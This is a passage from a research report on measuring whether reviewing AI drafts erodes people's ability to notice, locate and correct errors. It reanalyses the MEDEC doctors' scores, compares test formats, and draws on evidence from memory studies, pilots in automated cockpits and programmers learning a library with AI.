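Separating easy from hard errors narrows the range from 42 points to 17, without a model of how ability works. She noticed every easy error both times and fixed 45, so that part of her score is known. Without AI use, she could have fixed anywhere from none to all of the 10 hard errors. Her total is therefore between 45 and 55 of 60, or 75 to 92 percent, and the effect is between a loss of 8 points and a gain of 8.

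The one-way assumption may be false. Someone who has read hundreds of AI drafts might learn where errors tend to occur and notice some that a colleague who never used AI would miss. The principal stratum also leaves out the hard errors that the reviewer stopped noticing, which may be the ones she can no longer fix. A study can avoid conditioning on noticing by including some location-given items, which test correction separately.

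### Two doctors in MEDEC

The MEDEC dataset used in the contest also contains one of the few sets of human results for all three steps. Two doctors did the same tasks as the AI systems on 569 of the test notes. For each note, they judged whether it contained an error and, if so, gave the number of the faulty sentence and a correction.

Most of the notes are cases from medical board exams, and annotators with medical backgrounds wrote a wrong answer into each description. The rest are real notes from University of Washington hospitals, into which medical students inserted errors. Each of these errors had to contradict at least two other parts of the note.

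| | Error flag right | Sentence right | Similarity of correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor 1 | 0.796 | 0.659 | 0.453 |
| Doctor 2 | 0.716 | 0.668 | 0.712 |

Doctor 1 was better at noticing errors, the two were about equal at locating them, and Doctor 2 was much better at correcting them. Which doctor a hospital judged the better checker would therefore depend on the column it used. The columns also have different denominators, and none of them measures one step alone.

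Notes without errors count towards the first two scores. A doctor who correctly passes one gets a point for the flag and another for the sentence, although there was no sentence to find. A doctor who passed every note in the full test set would score 0.486 in both columns. The difference between the columns is more informative, because it is the share of notes that a doctor judged correctly but for which they gave the wrong sentence. That share was 13.7 percent for Doctor 1 and 4.8 percent for Doctor 2.

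Ben Abacha and colleagues also report rounded rates for each type of error. The counts below are reconstructed from those rates, which only certain whole numbers of notes can produce. They match both doctors' overall scores exactly.

| | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the notes scored | 238 | 288 |
| Noticed | 193 (81%) | 206 (72%) |
| Located | 158 (66%) | 191 (66%) |
| Located, as a share of those noticed | 82% | 93% |

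Both doctors have a joint localization score of about 0.66. Doctor 1 noticed more errors but correctly located a smaller share of those. Multiplying the noticing rate by the location rate gives 0.81 × 0.82 for Doctor 1 and 0.72 × 0.93 for Doctor 2.

The counts also imply that only 17 of Doctor 1's notes and 22 of Doctor 2's were clean, which is puzzling because nearly half of the test set was clean. If the doctors were scored on so few clean notes, their false-alarm rates are too uncertain to show whether Doctor 1 was more sensitive to errors or just more willing to report them.

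### What the correction scores leave out

The correction scores come only from notes where both the reference and the doctor supplied a correction. Each doctor is therefore scored only on errors they noticed, so the two doctors' scores cover different errors. Doctor 1 noticed more, and the extra errors may have been hard to fix, which could have lowered Doctor 1's correction score.

The reasoning behind principal strata shows how much this could matter. To match Doctor 2's noticing rate of 72 percent, Doctor 1 would have had to notice about 23 fewer errors. If those 23 were Doctor 1's worst corrections and all scored zero, removing them would raise Doctor 1's average from 0.453 to about 0.51, still far below Doctor 2's 0.712. This selection could explain less than a quarter of the gap, if the doctors' notes were equally difficult and Doctor 1 would have noticed any error that Doctor 2 noticed.

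Wording probably explains more. Doctor 1 tended to write longer corrections than Doctor 2, and words that aren't in the reference lower the similarity. In one example, a young man collapsed while playing baseball, and the seeded error replaced the reference diagnosis, hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, with aortic stenosis. Both doctors gave the right diagnosis. Doctor 2 changed only the disease name and matched the reference word for word. Doctor 1 retyped the sentence, reordered the findings, added one from elsewhere in the note and made a few typos.

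Doctor 1's sentence scores about 0.73 on the word-overlap formula used earlier for Mrs K.'s dose, while the uncorrected sentence, which still contains the wrong diagnosis, scores 0.92. The three measures in MEDEC are more sophisticated, but they also penalise valid answers that are worded differently from the reference. Doctor 2 lost credit for writing "X-linked agammaglobulinemia" where the reference had "Bruton agammaglobulinemia", another name for the same disease. Partly for this reason, *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026), a collection of medical tests for AI systems that includes MEDEC, uses AI models to judge open-ended answers.

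A third influence on the correction score is location. The score includes notes that a doctor flagged, even if the doctor identified the wrong sentence. In one case, a woman with signs of anaemia needed an endoscopy, and the seeded error was that the note had her complete a stool test instead. Doctor 1 flagged the note, objecting that the patient had not had proper follow-up after a cervical biopsy. Doctor 1 got credit for the flag because the note did contain an error, but received a lower correction score because the correction about the biopsy was compared with a reference about the endoscopy. Doctor 2 did not flag the note, so it was left out of Doctor 2's correction score.

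Results from an AI system give some idea of how much locating an error helps in correcting it. Ahmed, Jerome and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting*, ran GPT-4.1 on the MEDEC notes and got a correction score of 0.671. When they told the system which sentence was faulty, the score rose to 0.722. The rise probably understates the effect of location, because the second run would also have included errors that the system had failed to notice on its own.

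### A recording slip?

Doctor 1's trouble with location is concentrated in the hospital notes.

| | Error flag right | Sentence right | Similarity of correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor 1, exam notes | 0.813 | 0.767 | 0.491 |
| Doctor 1, hospital notes | 0.760 | 0.418 | 0.364 |
| Doctor 2, exam notes | 0.689 | 0.646 | 0.678 |
| Doctor 2, hospital notes | 0.772 | 0.713 | 0.774 |

On the hospital notes, the two doctors had nearly equal scores for flagging errors, but Doctor 2 gave the right sentence far more often. The rates imply that Doctor 1 judged 60 hospital notes correctly but gave the wrong sentence in 27 of them. On the exam notes, Doctor 1 gave the wrong sentence in 8 of the 143 judged correctly.

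This may be a real failure to locate errors, or Doctor 1 may have found the right sentences and written down the wrong numbers. If all 27 were numbering mistakes, Doctor 1's location score would rise from 0.659 to 0.765, and the apparent overall tie with Doctor 2 would become a clear lead.

If Doctor 1 made a numbering slip, it would have to be specific to the hospital notes, such as a batch in which the numbers had shifted by a line. The sentences are numbered from 0, so it would be easy to count from 1 and get every number wrong. But that habit would have affected the exam notes too, and Doctor 1 was nearly always right on those.

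The correction scores are evidence against a slip. Writing down the wrong number doesn't change the rewritten sentence, so if Doctor 1 had only slipped, the corrections should have been about as close to the reference as on the exam notes. Instead, their similarity fell from 0.491 on the exam notes to 0.364 on the hospital notes, while Doctor 2's rose. If the 33 correctly placed answers scored 0.491, the other 27 must have averaged about 0.21, as one might expect if Doctor 1 had rewritten the wrong sentences. But longer or looser wording on the hospital notes could also have lowered the scores.

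Each error the researchers put in a hospital note contradicted other parts of that note, so a doctor could notice the contradiction but blame the wrong sentence. She would then rightly flag the note as containing an error, but give the number of a correct sentence and rewrite that sentence to fit the error. Doctor 2 rarely did this, though Doctor 2 may have read the rest of the note more carefully.

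Anyone with the doctors' original answers could find out why Doctor 1's score is low by comparing each rewritten sentence with every sentence in the note. If Doctor 1's rewrites resemble the faulty sentences and the sentence numbers are off by a constant amount, the low score comes from a numbering error. If the rewrites resemble the sentences whose numbers Doctor 1 gave, Doctor 1 picked the wrong sentences.

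## Test formats that measure each step on its own

Researchers who want a separate score for each step have to change the task, because no reanalysis can recover a correction that nobody attempted. Some studies rely on a single response. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (2026), Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos showed education experts a piece of student work with a deliberately wrong score, labelled as coming from a person or an AI system, and based their outcome on the mark the expert then gave. An expert who kept the wrong score may have believed it, or may have thought it a little harsh but left it unchanged.

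Asking for all three answers about each note removes that ambiguity but creates another problem. A reviewer who sees the three questions on one screen knows, before she answers the first, that if she objects she will have to find the error and write a better version. She may keep quiet about an odd dose because she can't supply the right one, or she may object, fail to think of a correction, and go back to change her first answer. Either way, her noticing score now depends partly on her ability to correct. If a nurse forgets the correct doses during six months with AI, her noticing score could fall even though she can still sense when a dose looks odd.

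### When objecting takes more work

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), published in the *Harvard Data Science Review* in 2026, tested whether requiring corrections changes how often people reject AI output. Its 2,784 participants, recruited online in the United States, each checked ten greenhouse gas figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves and modelled the wrong ones on mistakes that language models had made with similar tables. Each screen showed one figure with the company's table, and participants judged whether the figure was correct. Half the participants, chosen at random, had to type the right value whenever they rejected a figure, while the others only had to reject it.

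To test whether first impressions mattered, the researchers made the first three figures either all right or all wrong. They therefore scored only the last seven, of which four were wrong and three right. People who had to type a value accepted more wrong figures than the other group but rejected fewer right ones. Their accuracy was 68 percent, compared with 66 percent for the other group (p = 0.028), but a regression that adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity, attitudes to AI and time spent found no difference in accuracy.

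Beck and colleagues call the rejection of a wrong figure a "correction", even when the participant never supplied another value, and they did not score the values people typed. In this report's terms, their "corrections" are hits, their "undercorrections" are misses and their "overcorrections" are false alarms. The study therefore measures noticing under two conditions, but not whether the people who rejected a figure knew the right one.

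A drop in both hits and false alarms suggests a stricter criterion, and the reported accuracy gives a rough check on whether sensitivity changed as well. Participants caught 82 percent of figures with a misread digit, about 77 percent of those taken from the wrong year or category of emissions, and 31 percent of those that broke the rules for what to count. If the four wrong figures included one of each kind, with wrong year and wrong category counted separately, the hit rate was about 67 percent. An overall accuracy of 67 percent then implies a false-alarm rate of about 33 percent. The table starts from those rates and assumes, for illustration, that having to type a value lowered the hit rate by four percentage points.

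| | H | F | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No value required | 0.69 | 0.38 | 66% | 0.80 | −0.10 |
| Value required, if only the criterion moved | 0.65 | 0.34 | 65% | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| Value required, at the accuracy reported | 0.65 | 0.28 | 68% | 0.97 | 0.10 |

A stricter criterion alone would have lowered accuracy slightly. For accuracy to reach 68 percent, false alarms had to fall by ten points, which also requires a higher d′. The pattern is the same for a larger or smaller drop in hits. If accuracy was equal, as the regression found, d′ would be almost unchanged. So the typing requirement made people more reluctant to object, but nothing suggests it made them worse at telling right figures from wrong ones. It may even have helped a little, because people who have to type the right value must go back to the table, where they may see that the figure they were about to reject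 is correct.

These estimates are rough because they pool tables of very different difficulty. A figure in one table was technically right, but recognising this required knowing two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity, and only 21 percent of people judged it correctly. That table alone could have produced many of the false alarms.

Extra work doesn't always make people object less. Baker and Anderson's students, who had to explain each inconsistency, objected to sound passages more often than students who only had to pick a sentence. Since the direction of the effect is hard to predict, it is safer to make every answer take equal effort. Beck and colleagues themselves start from the principle that people have no reason to favour one answer when all take the same work. Their task could have required everyone to type the value from the table, whether or not it matched the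 AI system's.

Using the same format at baseline and at the end is not enough, because objecting is harder for someone who no longer knows the right answer. If AI use has eroded that knowledge, the same requirement will deter more objections in the final test.

### Detecting in one session, correcting in another

In each of two experiments in *Text Revision* (Hacker et al., 1994), people tried to detect spelling, grammatical and meaning errors in a text in one session, then tried to correct the same errors in workbook-style exercises in a second session. The researchers classified every error by whether the person had detected it and whether they had corrected it. This required knowing which error a person had detected, so "detection" here covers both noticing and localization.

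| | Corrected as an exercise | Not corrected as an exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Detected in the text | Knew the answer and found the error | Found the error without knowing the answer |
| Not detected in the text | Knew the answer but missed the error | Missed the error and didn't know the answer |

A single-session test leaves the bottom row blank because it doesn't measure whether readers could correct the errors they missed. Suppose that a text contains 40 meaning errors. One reader detects 13 of them and corrects 12, a correction rate of 92 percent. She also knows how to correct 15 of the errors she missed. In total she can correct 27 of the 40 errors, or 68 percent, but she missed more than half of those 27.

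Those invented counts have the pattern that Hacker et al. found for grammatical and meaning errors. People rarely detected errors that they couldn't correct, but they often missed errors that they could. With spelling, knowing the correction may have been both necessary and sufficient for detecting errors, so people who could spell a word generally noticed when it was misspelt.

If knowledge is necessary for detection, a nurse who forgets the right doses will no longer be able to notice or correct wrong ones. But that depends on the kind of error, since a reviewer could notice a faulty expense claim without knowing which figure to change. The order of the sessions may also have strengthened the link, since a person who spots an error in one session has until the next to think about the answer.

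The second experiment tested whether people could be prompted to use what they already knew. Some participants answered comprehension questions, others answered questions about the surface of the text, and the rest answered none. Both groups that answered questions detected nearly twice as many meaning errors as the group that did not, but no more spelling or grammatical errors. The questions seem to have changed how people read, and presumably didn't teach anyone how to correct the errors. Adding a few questions to the final test but not the baseline could therefore hide a substantial decline in how well people notice errors.

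Plumb et al. (1994), in *Error-Correction in Text*, studied why writers and editors of all ages leave errors uncorrected. People might not know how to correct them (a knowledge deficit), or might know how but not use that knowledge (a processing deficit). They compared the number and type of seeded errors that high school and college students corrected in two texts under three conditions. For both age groups, the main obstacle was failing to detect the errors.

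They suggested that the processing deficit may have arisen because students had few strategies for finding errors, lacked motivation, or misunderstood the task. These explanations matter for test design because only the first describes a missing ability. A student who misunderstood the instructions could improve as soon as someone explained them. The same two deficits could underlie a loss of skill after AI use, but the result may not carry over to clinical notes, because students have practised the conventions of their language for years, while a doctor may meet a rarely used drug twice in a career.

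If the steps are tested in separate sessions, participants may remember the errors, discuss them or look up answers in between, and some won't come back. Beck and colleagues ran a survey on attitudes to AI a week before their main task so that the survey would not influence the task. Of the 3,187 people who completed the survey, only 1,230 (39 percent) finished the main task. Hospital staff would probably return more reliably than online workers, but researchers should check whether those who drop out scored worse in the first session. If they did, the group's average would rise even if nobody improved.

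### Location-given items

A location-given item based on Mrs K.'s note would highlight the words "once a day" as wrong, and the reviewer would only have to correct them. Every reviewer tries to correct every error, so the score doesn't depend on which errors they would have noticed.

The item also gives something away. A reviewer who has never heard of methotrexate now knows that "once a day" is wrong, and might write "once a week" because the folic acid in the same sentence is weekly. If a person knows a share k of the answers and guesses correctly a share g of the rest, she will score:

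k + (1 − k) × g

If g is 0.2, the nurse who knew 60 of 100 drug doses and then forgot 15 would score 68 percent before and 56 percent after, so a 15-point loss would look like a 12-point loss. In general, the measured loss is the true loss multiplied by 1 − g. Researchers can estimate g by giving the items to educated people with no medical training, and can lower it by choosing errors with many plausible replacements. An unusual dose works better than a choice between "increase" and "decrease", because anyone told that one of those words is wrong can infer that the other is right.

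The noticing test and the location-given items can use the same errors or different ones. Hacker et al. used the same ones, so they could tell who knew an answer and still missed the error, but the first test may then influence the second. The noticing test also has to come first, because a person who has been shown an error will recognise it in the note. The alternative is to make two sets of errors, A and B, of similar difficulty. Half the nurses look for the errors in set A and correct those in set B with the locations given, and the other half do the opposite. This prevents carryover of particular errors, but it can only compare average rates, because no nurse meets the same error in both forms.

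Separate scores can't be multiplied to predict how people perform at work. At baseline, the nurse who knows 60 doses notices 60 percent of the errors and corrects 60 percent when someone shows her where they are. Multiplying the two gives 36 percent, but she notices and corrects 60 percent, because both steps depend on the same knowledge. A study should therefore include some ordinary notes in which people do all the steps, to measure the joint score and how much the steps depend on one another.

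### Questions in a fixed order

A computer can ask the questions one at a time and lock each answer. The reviewer reads a note and rates how sure she is that it contains an error. Next, she picks the sentence most likely to be wrong, even if she thinks the note is sound. The computer asks her for a correction only after she has answered both questions. If she then tries to correct a dose and decides the original was right, the scorer can record that she changed her mind and still keep her first judgment.

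If everyone has to pick a sentence, even in notes they approve, objecting takes no more work than approving, and researchers learn which sentences people pick in the notes they approved. Suppose a reviewer approves 40 faulty notes of five sentences each and picks the right sentence in 20 of them. Blind guessing would produce about 8, so she had some evidence about those errors but not enough, by her criterion, to object.

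Even when answers are locked, reviewers learn after two or three notes that a request for a correction will follow, and they may again hesitate to object. Researchers can avoid this by asking for all the noticing judgments first, without mentioning the other questions, and then going through the notes again for the rest. This works only once, because people who took the baseline test in a deskilling study will know what to expect six months later. The comparison group will too, so the groups remain comparable as long as forewarning affects both equally.

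If the computer asks for a correction only when a note is faulty, the request reveals the error. Anyone who approved the note then learns that she made a mistake, and she may object more readily from then on. In Beck and colleagues' study, whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong had no meaningful effect on how people judged the next seven, but the participants had to judge for themselves how the AI system was doing. Being told about a mistake is a stronger signal, so the correction questions should come after the last noticing judgment.

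### Hints revealed one at a time

Researchers can combine the ordinary note and the location-given item by moving each reviewer from one to the other and recording the stage at which she corrects the error. She first works on the note without help. If she doesn't correct the error, the computer tells her that the note contains one. If she still doesn't correct it, the computer highlights the sentence that contains it. Winograd and Johnston similarly asked children increasingly direct questions, but they tested only whether the children would mention an odd sentence.

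This format can separate losses that an ordinary test combines. In the table, two imaginary groups of nurses each corrected an average of 14 of 20 errors without help at baseline and 11 after six months with AI.

| Errors corrected | Baseline, both groups | First group, after | Second group, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without help | 14 | 11 | 11 |
| After learning that the note contains an error | 2 | 4 | 2 |
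| After seeing the faulty sentence | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Never | 2 | 2 | 5 |

The first group can still correct 18 of the 20 errors, but now needs a hint for seven of them instead of four. The second group can no longer correct three of the errors, even when someone points to the sentence. The first row alone would not have shown any difference between the two groups.

People may need the first hint for several reasons, though. A nurse who succeeds after it may have skimmed the note, or may have suspected the dose and decided not to say so. A confidence rating before the first hint helps to separate the two. Scoring rules also matter, because an impatient participant will wait for hints if there is no penalty and guess if the penalty is large.

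Each hint also changes the conditions for the next answer. By the time a reviewer sees the highlighted sentence, she has read the note three times and had longer to think than someone shown the location at the start. Researchers can check for this by showing some people the location immediately. If they correct fewer errors than the people who reached the same point through hints, the extra reading has contributed to the score. The test also needs sound notes, for which any first hint would be false. The simplest solution is to collect first responses to every note, sound and faulty, and reveal the hints only in a second round.

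### Errors planted in clinical cases

All these formats give up some realism. In *Recovery at the edge of error*, Patel, Cohen and colleagues (2011) studied, in the laboratory and in more natural conditions, how critical care clinicians detected and corrected errors. They compared attending physicians, who have finished training and lead the team, with residents, who are still in training. Both groups made errors, detected them and recovered from them. The attending physicians corrected errors as soon as they detected them, and were better at detecting errors when this required combining several elements of a case. The residents were more cautious, recovered more slowly and detected errors that were more procedural.

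The attending physicians corrected errors soon after detecting them, so a single score would have lost little information. The residents took longer, and a test with a strict time limit could have recorded their slow corrections as missing ones. The two groups also detected different kinds of errors, so a deskilling study that seeded only wrong doses might miss a decline in the ability to connect a symptom on one page with a test result on another.

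In the laboratory studies that Patel, Shine and Almoosa (2014) describe in *Error Recovery in the Wilderness of ICU*, individual physicians identified fewer than half of the errors planted in clinical cases. In the same line of research, an attending physician then presented two such cases to a team during hospital rounds. Teams identified and corrected more errors than individuals had, but their discussions also introduced new errors, some of which nobody corrected. Counting only the planted errors would have shown the improvement but missed the new errors. Team results also can't show how skilled each member is, since one doctor may notice the problem and another supply the answer.

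For the third stage, Patel and colleagues analysed nine hours of recordings from ordinary intensive care rounds, covering 34 patients. They planted no errors, so they identified errors from the transcripts with the help of an attending physician who had not taken part. This improves on a diary, because an outsider can count errors that the team never recognised. But the researchers classified an error as unresolved both when nobody noticed it and when somebody asked a question that went unanswered, so the category combines failures to notice with failures to follow up.

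The chapter also mentions a pilot study by Kubose, Patel and Jordan, who followed one attending physician, one resident and one medical student in intensive care. The chapter prints the results in square brackets, like reference numbers, but they appear to be counts. If so, the attending physician detected 18 errors and corrected 15 (83 percent), the resident detected 13 and corrected 8 (62 percent), and the student detected 8 and corrected 2 (25 percent). One would expect people with less knowledge to correct a smaller share of the errors they detect, but each figure comes from one person, and the three did not face the same errors.

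A simulation can combine a realistic setting with errors that the researchers control. In *Approaching the Limits of Knowledge*, Razzouk, Cohen and colleagues built a virtual intensive care unit for this purpose. A deskilling study could use such a simulation to check whether skill losses seen on short notes also appear when clinicians have other things to attend to.

### Choosing among the formats

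Beck and colleagues suggest having one group of people judge the AI system's answers and a second group correct the answers the first group rejects, so that the judges don't have the work of correcting. A test of correction skill should give the second group all the faulty items, since otherwise the judges would decide which errors anyone tries to correct. The two groups also need similar attitudes to AI. In the emissions study, people who were more sceptical of AI let fewer wrong figures through and were more accurate overall, though they rejected more right figures. Random assignment usually balances such differences if the groups are large, but a hospital that lets volunteers choose their role would probably not get comparable groups.

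| Format | What it isolates | What it distorts |
|---|---|---|
| All three answers on one screen | No single step, but it gives the joint score | The demand for a correction changes how readily people object |
| Separate sessions with the same errors | Knowledge of the answer, including for errors the person missed | People may remember errors or look up answers, and some don't return |
| Location-given items | Correction, for every error | The highlight reveals that something is wrong, so guesses succeed more often |
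| Fixed order with locked answers | The first judgment, before any attempt to correct | People learn which questions are coming, and a request to correct can reveal an error |
| Hints revealed one at a time | The step at which a person gets stuck | Rereading and extra time raise the later scores |
| Different people judge and correct | Noticing without the burden of correcting, and correction if the second group gets every error | No result for one person across the steps, and the groups may differ |
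| Planted errors in cases or rounds | Performance under realistic conditions | Silence is ambiguous, and teams share the credit |

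## Why correction might fall while noticing holds

People can recognise that an answer is wrong without remembering the right one. A nurse who has spent six months approving AI-drafted notes might see methotrexate listed as "once a day" and think it looks wrong, but no longer be able to say what the dose should be. If AI use often leaves people in this state, a deskilling study will find that they correct fewer errors but notice as many as before.

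1. Noticing can rest on recognition, because the faulty text is in front of the reader and she only has to judge it. To correct it, she has to produce the right version, often from memory.
2. Without practice, people lose the ability to produce an answer sooner than the ability to recognise it.
3. People who review AI output go on judging text but stop producing it.

The first step holds only when the answer isn't at hand. Eve could copy Mrs K.'s dose from the prescription however much she had forgotten. The argument applies to reviewers who have to rely on what they know, such as a doctor judging whether a treatment suits a patient or a programmer reading code that has no written specification.

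Even then, noticing an error differs from recognition in a memory experiment, where people usually see the right answer and have to recognise it. A reviewer with a faulty note sees only the wrong answer and has to reject it. She may do so because "once a day" looks unfamiliar beside methotrexate, or because she remembers "once a week" and sees that the note differs. The second method relies on the same memory as correction, so losing that memory would remove both abilities. The results of Hacker et al. suggest that this method is common.

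Unfamiliarity is also a better cue for some errors than others. A weekly dose of 150 mg would stand out to anyone who has read hundreds of these notes, but 10 mg in place of 15 mg would not, because both are ordinary doses. So if noticing holds while correction falls, it should do so mainly for errors that look odd in themselves.

### Recognition and recall over long intervals

The second step has the best evidence. In *Fifty Years of Memory for Names and Faces*, Bahrick, Bahrick and Wittlinger (1975) tested 392 people on their high school classmates, from a few months to almost 48 years after graduation. People could pick a classmate's portrait out from among strangers' portraits about 90 percent of the time for some 35 years. They did much worse at listing classmates' names without a prompt, and their scores fell steadily with time.

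The graduates had seen these faces almost daily for years, whereas a doctor may have come across a rare drug twice. In Bahrick's later work on Spanish learned at school, people lost much of what they knew in the first few years and then kept the rest almost unchanged for decades. This suggests that a study testing staff after six months with AI would test them while they were still quickly losing any knowledge they had stopped using.

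*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 189 results from 53 articles. After more than a year without practice, the average loss was 1.4 standard deviations. Losses were smaller in studies that used recognition tests, which is consistent with the argument. They were also smaller for physical tasks than for cognitive ones, which matters for the pilots described below.

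Neither source establishes what happens to a reviewer. Most people in these studies had stopped using the skill or knowledge, but someone who checks AI drafts still reads about doses every day. Each correct draft shows her the right answer again, which might refresh her ability to produce it as well as recognise it.

### Whether checking counts as practice

*Process-Constituted Intelligence* (Richardson, Varlet and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that people who use generative tools shift their effort from producing work to checking it. That supports the third step, although the paper adds that it is unclear whether any harm extends to skills people have already built. Solving problems oneself does seem to matter for skill. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026), people solved logic puzzles before, during and after a period when they could ask an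 AI for help. Those who asked for help did worse once it was gone, and those who did more of the reasoning themselves gained more ability. People who already reason more may also improve faster, so the second result doesn't prove that the effort caused the gain.

The claim that reviewers keep practising judgement is shakier. A reviewer practises noticing errors only if she reads closely, the drafts contain errors, and she finds out whether she was right. If one note in fifty is faulty and she reads twenty a day, she will see about two faulty notes in a five-day week, and nobody may ever tell her about the ones she missed. Approving sound notes might keep her familiar with what a normal note looks like, but it gives her little practice at catching a bad one. In colonoscopy, where doctors still did the looking, one study found that after months of using AI they detected fewer growths without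 it than before.

### Airline pilots and instrument failures

Airline pilots have worked this way for much longer, supervising automatic systems that fly the aircraft for most of the journey. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a NASA simulator. The pilots flew with various automatic systems on and off, and the researchers graded them on hand flying, navigation and recognising failures.

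For the last of these, the researchers disabled the system that warns crews about faulty instruments, without telling the pilots, and then introduced three failures. The pilot's own altimeter lagged, his heading indicator gave the wrong direction, and a blockage made every airspeed reading in the cockpit wrong. A second pilot, who was working with the researchers, carried out orders but gave no advice. The table shows how many of the 16 pilots did each thing.

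| | Altimeter | Heading indicator | Airspeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said that something was wrong | 16 | 15 | 16 |
| Checked other instruments | 11 | 10 | 15 |
| Diagnosed the problem | 13 | 9 | 15 |
| Left the assigned altitude or heading, or came close to a stall | 12 | 6 | 15 |

Pilots noticed 47 of the 48 failures, meaning they said that something was wrong. They diagnosed 37. Diagnosis is closest to localization, though it also includes identifying the kind of fault. Still, 33 of the failures ended with the aircraft off its assignment or near a stall, which is the nearest thing to a failed correction. This looks like the pattern the argument describes.

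The gap between sensing and diagnosing faults isn't evidence of a loss of skill, because Casner and colleagues had no scores from before these pilots began using automation and no comparison group that had flown without it. Diagnosing a fault is harder than sensing one for any pilot, so the gap may have been just as wide thirty years earlier.

The rows also don't record the order of events. Pilots who followed the faulty altimeter for more than 300 feet set off an altitude alarm, and some may have spoken up only after hearing it. At least nine pilots both diagnosed the altimeter fault and left their assigned altitude (13 + 12 − 16). They may have diagnosed it too late, or known early on and still not acted. Of the 11 who checked the other altimeters, seven also left their assigned altitude.

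After the airspeed failure, the pilots had no correct reading to switch to, so they had to recognise an approaching stall from the warning and respond. At the first warning, 14 pilots lowered the nose but only five added thrust. Half the pilots had at least four warnings, and one had 13.

### What the pilots kept

The rest of the test is evidence against the argument. Flying by hand means producing the right control movements, so the skill should have faded, but it was mostly intact. During arrival, with the autopilot off and no display showing them how to move the controls, the pilots went off course on one of 48 assignments, missed the assigned speed on seven and the altitude on five. With the autopilot on, the figures were zero, four and one, and the researchers found no significant effect of automation in this phase. Only two of the 16 pilots said they ever practised with both aids off.

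Casner and colleagues partly repeated a 1971 study by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, who trained pilots to proficiency and tested them after four months without flying. The pilots' well-learned hand-eye skills barely declined, but their cognitive skills, including recalling procedures and recognising abnormal situations, declined significantly. So one form of noticing faded, although the argument implies that noticing should last.

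The navigation results were more surprising. When the pilots had to find their way without the flight computer, all but one remembered how to tune a radio beacon correctly, though none of them said they practised this. But four pilots failed to descend to an altitude they had just read from the chart and said aloud. Seven misjudged where to break off the landing, and six then flew the wrong heading. Only one pilot completed the exercise without an error of this kind.

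These pilots had the right answer printed in front of them, so they didn't need to recall it, but they lost track of where they were and what came next. Those whose minds wandered more often made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. With 16 pilots, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8, and the pilots who daydreamed more may simply have been having a bad day overall. Casner and colleagues suggest that some pilots had fallen out of the habit of following the flight while the computer handled it.

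The pilots' skills therefore divided into physical and cognitive, as one would expect from the review by Arthur and colleagues, and not into recognising and producing. The pilots also did well at tuning the beacon, the closest thing in the simulator to recalling a fact. That weakens the case for restricting the argument to facts and words, even though a drug dose has little in common with steering.

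### Programmers learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied people who check code, which is closer to reviewing AI output. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python at least weekly but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two programming tasks using Trio. Half had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution if asked. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz, worth 27 points, without AI.

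The researchers considered four types of question but left out code writing, because syntax errors would have affected the scores and people can easily fix such errors with a search or an AI query.

| Question type | What it asks for | Outcome it scores |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging | Identify an error in code and diagnose it | Localization, combined with explanation |
| Code reading | Say what a piece of code does | None of the three |
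| Conceptual | Understand the principles behind the library | None of the three |
| Code writing (left out) | Write code, or choose the right way to write it | Would have come closest to correction |

The debugging questions would measure noticing only if some of them showed correct code and asked whether anything was wrong. Understanding code and programming concepts helps people notice, locate and correct errors, since a programmer who doesn't know what a line does can hardly judge it. But a person could do well on code-reading and conceptual questions and still overlook a bug.

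Anthropic, the AI company where Shen and Tamkin did the research, reports that the group with AI averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67 percent. The gap was largest on debugging questions and smallest on code reading. The comparison of question types is weaker evidence than the overall result because it was exploratory, with only 26 people in each group and a handful of questions of each type.

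If people who work with AI kept their judgement in practice, debugging should have held up better than the other skills. Shen and Tamkin offer a good reason why it didn't. Programmers without AI ran into a median of three errors during the tasks and had to resolve them, while those with AI ran into a median of one. Because the assistant's code was correct, its users had fewer chances to see what wrong code looks like. This supports the doubt about the third step, correction, but the study can't show whether correction suffered more than localization, because no question asked for a correction.

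Everyone in the study began without any knowledge of Trio, so the 17-point gap is skill that the AI users failed to gain in an hour, rather than skill they lost. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) also distinguishes using existing abilities from forming new ones. Richardson and colleagues note that medical educators call the failure to form new skills never-skilling.

The recognition argument applies only to people who once had the knowledge and lost it. A nurse who learned that a drug is given weekly and then forgot may still find "once a day" odd, because some of the old knowledge remains. It won't look odd to a nurse who trained with AI from her first day and never learned the dose. A hospital that wants to know whether staff can still notice errors after they lose the ability to correct them should therefore analyse its experienced and newly trained staff separately.

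Scores also varied widely with how the programmers used the assistant. Four people who repeatedly asked it to debug or check their code averaged 24 percent. Seven who asked it only about concepts and fixed their own errors averaged 65 percent. People chose their own approach, and those who kept asking for fixes may have been less able to begin with.

### Giving up before the answer

A person may also fail to correct an error because she stops trying. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 online participants in total, two using fraction problems and one using reading comprehension questions. Half of the participants worked with an AI assistant that already had the answers. The researchers then removed it without warning and gave everyone the same three problems to solve alone. Participants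 could skip any problem, got the same pay however many they solved, and knew wrong answers carried no penalty.

In the table, the last column for each group leaves out the skipped problems. It comes from the group averages.

| Experiment | Solved, AI group | Solved, control | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, control | Solved when tried, AI group | Solved when tried, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
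| 1, fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% | 71% | 83% |
| 2, fractions | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% | 79% | 83% |
| 3, reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% | 83% | 90% |

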